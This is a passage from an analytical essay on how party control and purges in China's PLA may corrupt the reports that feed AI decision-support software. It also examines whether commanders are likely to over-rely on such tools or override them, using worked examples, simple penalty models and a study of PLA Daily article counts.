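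Designers can ease the conflict by comparing how many faults each check finds for the time it takes. Suppose checking the image's date takes ten seconds and reveals a serious fault in five cases out of 100, while weighing the other model's objection takes two minutes and reveals a further three. Checking the date finds 20 times as many faults per minute, so the date should always be on the screen. The commander can weigh the objection only for decisions that he has time to reconsider and can't easily reverse, such as committing the whole column to one bridge.

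## Party control, purges and the honesty of the data

The PLA's political system affects both what officers report and what they risk by rejecting a software recommendation. A commander can tell from a report's date that it is new, but not whether its author was afraid to tell the truth. Foreign analysts disagree about whether this system makes commanders more likely to over-rely on the software or to reject its advice. They rely mostly on inference because none of them has data on how PLA headquarters use the software.

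Political commissars serve alongside commanders, and the "Chairman Responsibility System" routes all major military decisions through Xi Jinping, according to *Why Xi's Search for Loyalty is Strangling the PLA's Effectiveness* (Small Wars Journal, 2026). Xi has also removed many of the PLA's leaders. Fravel's *Assessing Xi's Unprecedented Purges of China's Military* puts the top leadership at about 176 posts and cites a database in which 101 officers who served at those levels have lost their positions or disappeared. On 24 January 2026 the defence ministry announced investigations of Zhang Youxia, the PLA's most senior general, and Liu Zhenli, who ran the Joint Staff Department. Only Xi and one general, a career discipline inspector, now remain on the Central Military Commission.

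### How often PLA Daily defends the commander

Jaehwan Lim, a professor of international relations at Aoyama Gakuin University in Japan, compared these purges with what the military prints about AI. His study, which War on the Rocks published in August 2026, covers more than 145,000 PLA Daily articles from January 2018 to June 2026. He used Chinese keywords to select about 57,000 articles on AI, command or party control, then searched their full text for combinations of keywords and nearby phrases.

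| PLA Daily articles that | 2018 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| mention AI, intelligentization or unmanned systems | 967 | 2,513 | 2.6-fold |
| assert the human commander's final authority | 45 | 153 | 3.4-fold |
| link AI to training data or data quality | 9 | 77 | 8.6-fold |

Lim writes that the newspaper repeats its assertion of human authority more and more often. That is correct, but much of the increase comes from the newspaper publishing more about AI. If these assertions had only kept pace with AI coverage, about 117 articles would have contained them in 2025. Growth in coverage therefore accounts for about 72 of the 108 additional articles. As a share of AI coverage, articles with these assertions rose from 4.7% to 6.1%.

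Articles that link AI to command are a better baseline, because an article about drone engines wouldn't be expected to mention the commander's authority. Lim reports that these articles roughly tripled. If the assertions had grown at the same rate, there would have been about 135 in 2025, only 18 fewer than the actual count. The newspaper has kept up its message as its interest in AI has grown, but the counts don't show that it has become much more insistent.

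The method also limits what the counts mean. Lim counted an article if it explicitly placed the final decision or the responsibility with a person, in phrases such as "the commander decides" or "human-in-the-loop". Such a search could pick up an article that only describes a foreign weapon in those terms. Lim says his numbers measure how often the newspaper frames an issue in certain ways and don't replace a close reading of each article.

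Lim also finds that the newspaper defends human command in operational terms well over 20 times as often as in terms of party control. This fits the argument from responsibility. But he warns against reading too much into the ratio, because professional and political purposes overlap in the PLA. An officer who writes that only commanders can bear responsibility may also be protecting his profession from political interference.

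### How a false report becomes bad advice

Suppose the brigade commander has to get 40 vehicles across a river. He can use a sound bridge, which will take 90 minutes, or his engineers' ferries. Each ferry carries two vehicles and needs 30 minutes for a round trip. The engineers have reported ten working ferries, but they have only six.

With ten ferries, the brigade would need two trips and 60 minutes, so the software recommends the ferries. But the brigade has only six, so it needs four trips and 120 minutes. The software calculated correctly from a false ferry count, and the commander arrives half an hour later than he would have by the bridge.

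Neither an explanation nor a second model would reveal the fault, because both would rely on the same false report from that morning. The commander could send someone to count the ferries, but only if he already suspected his engineers.

False reports do more lasting damage when engineers train software on them. Suppose 60 of 100 past crossings finished on time, but units also recorded 30 of the 40 late ones as on time. A model trained on these records will estimate the chance of an on-time crossing at 90% instead of 60%. That estimate will look accurate when evaluators test it against other records from the same units, because those records also show 90%. More such records would only make the wrong figure look more certain.

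Engineers could correct for exaggeration if it were constant and they had some honest results to compare the reports with. But if officers exaggerate more after each round of arrests, a correction based on last year's reports will be too small this year.

Lim distinguishes systems that depend on human reports from those that depend mainly on sensors. Readiness assessments, logistics data and personnel records pass through people who may gain by changing them. Software that tracks submarines or recognizes targets in images is less affected because it relies less on such reports. In the example, a camera at the riverbank could show six ferries whatever the engineers had written, but not whether the engines worked or the crews were trained.

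Sensors could also make false reporting harder, a possibility that Lim does not explore. When the Rocket Force brigade replaced instructors' partly impressionistic marks with automatic analysis of its training data, it left less room for inflated scores. If the PLA recorded fuel use, engine hours and firing results automatically, its software might detect reports that don't match those records. Officers would still control other inputs, such as which exercises to hold and how difficult to make them.

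It is unknown how much officers falsify reports or whether the purges have made this worse. Pierce (2026) predicts in *The Inevitability of Chinese Military Purges* that officers who fear visible failure will hold more scripted exercises and inflate their readiness reports. He adds that observers have long seen such habits in the PLA, so the purges can't be their only cause. Nye (2026), a pseudonymous analyst of Chinese elite politics, goes further in *The Mountaintop Mirage* and claims that the officer corps no longer passes honest assessments upwards. He offers no measurements of reporting and relies partly on research that found civilian officials choose inaction when one failure can end a career.

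### What the newspaper leaves unconnected

PLA Daily publishes articles about bad data and about false reports, but Lim found none that links pressure within the military to misreport to the data its AI uses. This is his second main finding.

The newspaper treats data quality as an engineering problem, with some sophistication. About 340 articles link AI to training data, sampling or data governance, including 71 in the first half of 2026. One warns that a model trained on skewed data may direct fire at secondary targets. Others warn that narrow training sets lead to a "high score, low ability" trap.

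Falsification is also a growing topic. The phrase "data fabrication" (数据造假) appeared six times in 2025 and 24 times in the first six months of 2026, and terms for false or concealed reporting appear in 50 to 70 articles a year. Well over 100 articles discuss both AI and data integrity. Lim searched for a link between the two under several wordings, but found only discussions of civilian statistical fraud, enemy manipulation and technical flaws in datasets.

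The leadership has acknowledged that units falsify results. According to Lim, the Central Military Commission warned against "false war-preparedness" and "fabricated training results" in disciplinary regulations it issued at the end of 2025. These appear to be the rules covered in South China Morning Post's *Chinese military issues new rules to ‘prioritise strict political discipline’* (2025). They may explain part of the increase in articles on fabrication, since PLA Daily would be expected to publicize new regulations.

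Lim offers two explanations for the newspaper's silence. Authors may see the connection but be unable to publish it, because they would have to name Xi's purges as a cause of false reporting, or they may not have seen it. He says that open sources can't show which is right, but that his argument holds either way. Even if authors see the problem and just can't write about it, he argues, the PLA can't debate it in its own press, circulate corrective doctrine there or train against it.

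The PLA can still work on the problem, so this conclusion is too strong if it rules that out. Inspectors can check ferries without an article in PLA Daily, and engineers can discuss unreliable records in secret documents or specialist journals, which Lim did not search. A keyword search can also miss indirect criticism, which Chinese military authors often use to make sensitive points. Still, to fix readiness data they suspect is false, engineers would have to accuse particular officers of lying, which is much harder than asking for a larger dataset.

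The idea that political pressure could contaminate military AI is older than Lim's study. In March 2025, the Foreign Policy Research Institute argued, without offering data, that AI planning tools trained on censored intelligence could give Beijing an inflated view of its chances in a war over Taiwan. Lim adds evidence of how thoroughly the official newspaper avoids the subject, but he doesn't show that false reports have reached any military model.

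### AI as a substitute for distrusted officers

The opposing thesis is that the same distrust is likely to make leaders rely more on machines. In the Foreign Affairs essay *China's AI Arsenal*, Bresnick, Probasco and McFaul (2026) write that China's leaders "do not trust the PLA's chain of command" and fear that it will be overmatched in a fast-moving conflict. They suggest that the PLA may be tempted to use decision-support systems as alternatives to a weak and inexperienced officer corps. They also warn that overreliance on computer-generated analysis could lead the PLA to misread military and diplomatic signals.

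The essay by Probasco and two colleagues draws on thousands of procurement requests, but the claim about motive is less certain in their tender study than the essay suggests. In the study's summary, they state as fact that the PLA views AI decision support systems as a way to compensate for weak officers. In the body, they write only that the PLA "may be particularly interested" in such systems for this reason, and the footnote cites an earlier essay by Bresnick rather than any tender.

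Other evidence makes the motive plausible, especially the leadership's long campaign against commanders with the "five incapables". But the PLA was interested in AI for command by 2016, and armies without such purges, including the American one, buy similar software. The timing is also inconclusive. CSIS's *The Purges Within China’s Military Are Even Deeper Than You Think* dates the second and larger round of purges to about 2023, so it overlaps with the tenders of 2023 and 2024. However, those tenders can't be a response to Zhang Youxia's fall in 2026.

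Distrust can also mean doubt about officers' competence or doubt about their loyalty. Bresnick, Probasco and McFaul are mainly concerned with competence. *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs* (Nouwens, 2025) suggests that continued corruption at high rank could lead the leadership to seek AI-enabled command as a way around disloyalty. A leader who doubted his officers' competence would want software that gave them better plans. One who doubted their loyalty might want software that reported their decisions to him or took some decisions away from them. Overriding the first kind of system could be a mistake, while overriding the second could be disobedience. The published tenders don't show which kind the leadership wants.

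Lim objects that PLA Daily has given AI a supporting role since 2018 and contains almost no support for substituting it for commanders' judgment. He argues that if AI is replacing the judgment of weakened commanders, the leadership is imposing this on a military that publicly says the opposite. He adds that substitution would not work well, because false reports would corrupt the software meant to make up for bad officers.

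The second half of this objection is stronger than the first. Xi chairs the commission that publishes PLA Daily, so it's hard to read its articles as the views of a military that disagrees with him. PLA Daily's position is also compatible with heavy dependence on machines, since a commander who always approves whichever plan the software ranks first still makes the final decision. Lim and his opponents are partly relying on evidence about different questions.

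| Question | Procurement records | PLA Daily |
|---|---|---|
| What software do units want? | Direct evidence, for unclassified requests | Little evidence |
| Why do they want it? | Only if the request gives a reason | The officially approved reasons |
| Who should decide, according to the PLA? | Little evidence | Direct evidence of the public position |
| Do officers follow the software's advice? | No evidence | No evidence |

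Bresnick himself wrote, in an article for the American think tank CEPA, that the PLA's centralized decision-making may inhibit its use of AI decision support. Leaders may still want a tool that their own system makes hard to use, but their distrust is weak evidence that those below them rely on software.

### The risks of contradicting an endorsed machine

Under centralized command, an officer who rejects advice from software his superiors endorsed may seem to be criticizing them. But if he follows bad advice, they may blame him rather than the system they chose. Which risk he fears more depends on how they punish each mistake.

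Suppose that p is the chance that the recommendation is wrong, F is the punishment for following bad advice and O is the punishment for overriding good advice. An officer who cares only about punishment will override when:

p × F > (1 − p) × O, which means p > O / (O + F)

If an officer faces equal punishment for wrongly overriding the machine and for following bad advice, he overrides when the advice is more likely wrong than right. If the punishment for a mistaken override is four times as severe, he waits until he is 80% sure the machine is wrong. If the punishment for following bad advice is four times as severe, he rejects any recommendation with more than a 20% chance of being wrong. The same hierarchy can therefore produce blind acceptance in one headquarters and excessive caution in another.

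Published sources don't show whether the PLA punishes officers more severely for following bad advice from AI or for overriding it. The public insistence that the commander bears responsibility should make following bad advice dangerous. But an unnamed analyst told the South China Morning Post that the 2017 version of the disciplinary rules was aimed partly at officers who were "passive and negligent" in carrying out orders. If a superior has ordered a brigade to use its new software, repeated overrides might look like such negligence. This is an inference, because the available account of the rules doesn't mention AI.

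An officer may also ask his superiors instead of choosing whether to follow the system's advice. Suppose the penalty is 1 for following bad advice, 4 for a mistaken override, and 0.3 for asking, which makes him look indecisive whether or not the advice is right. If he minimizes his expected penalty, he will ask whenever the chance that the advice is wrong is between 30% and 92.5%. Because he decides for himself only when the answer is fairly clear, a log of his decisions may show neither automation bias nor algorithm aversion.

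Kareem Korayem argues in Small Wars Journal that junior officers pass decisions upwards to avoid political risk, and that modern command systems encourage this by letting Beijing see what the officers see. AI might bring them information faster without making them any freer to act on it. The delay can increase the number of missiles a strike needs. In his example of a strike on a moving ship, 7 to 33 missiles might give an 80% chance of a hit if the process takes 15 minutes, but a two-hour process would require more than 100.

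Some evidence is consistent with slower decisions. Nye reports that exercises around Taiwan took three to four days to get from political directive to deployment in 2024, and 12 to 19 days in 2025. He attributes the delay to vacant commands, but other causes are possible, and the figures don't measure the effect of software. Larry Wortzel, an American specialist on the PLA, told The Washington Times (2025) that giving commissars equal standing with commanders may also hinder rapid decisions with AI. In the river example, a second approval could use up the ten minutes, but a commissar who asked about the scout's report might save the column.

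False reporting makes an override even riskier. Suppose the brigade commander himself approved the false report of ten ferries to please his superiors. He knows that the software's recommendation is wrong, but he can't explain why without admitting that he lied. He could follow the advice and arrive late, or invent another reason for using the bridge. An officer could also change the inputs until the software recommended the plan he wanted. The record would then show that the commander and the software agreed, though no source reports such a case.

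The PLA's command culture varies, however. Breaking Defense (2024) reports that some Chinese officers have called for more flexibility, and quotes an analyst who expects better processing to move key decisions towards the edge of military networks. Lim (2024), in *Solving What Principal-Agent Problem?*, argues that excessive delegation and weak oversight in the Party's relations with the military motivated earlier reforms. His argument concerns control of the army as a whole, so a brigade commander might still have considerable freedom to reject a recommended crossing.

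The purges may also change who makes these decisions. Small Wars Journal cites a Pentagon view that the purges could improve readiness in the long term. Nye is much more pessimistic. He accepts that the new commanders have stronger technical credentials than the men they replaced, but says they lack the political standing to resist pressure from above. If he is right, the new commanders may be better at recognizing a bad recommendation but still hesitate to reject one their superiors favour.
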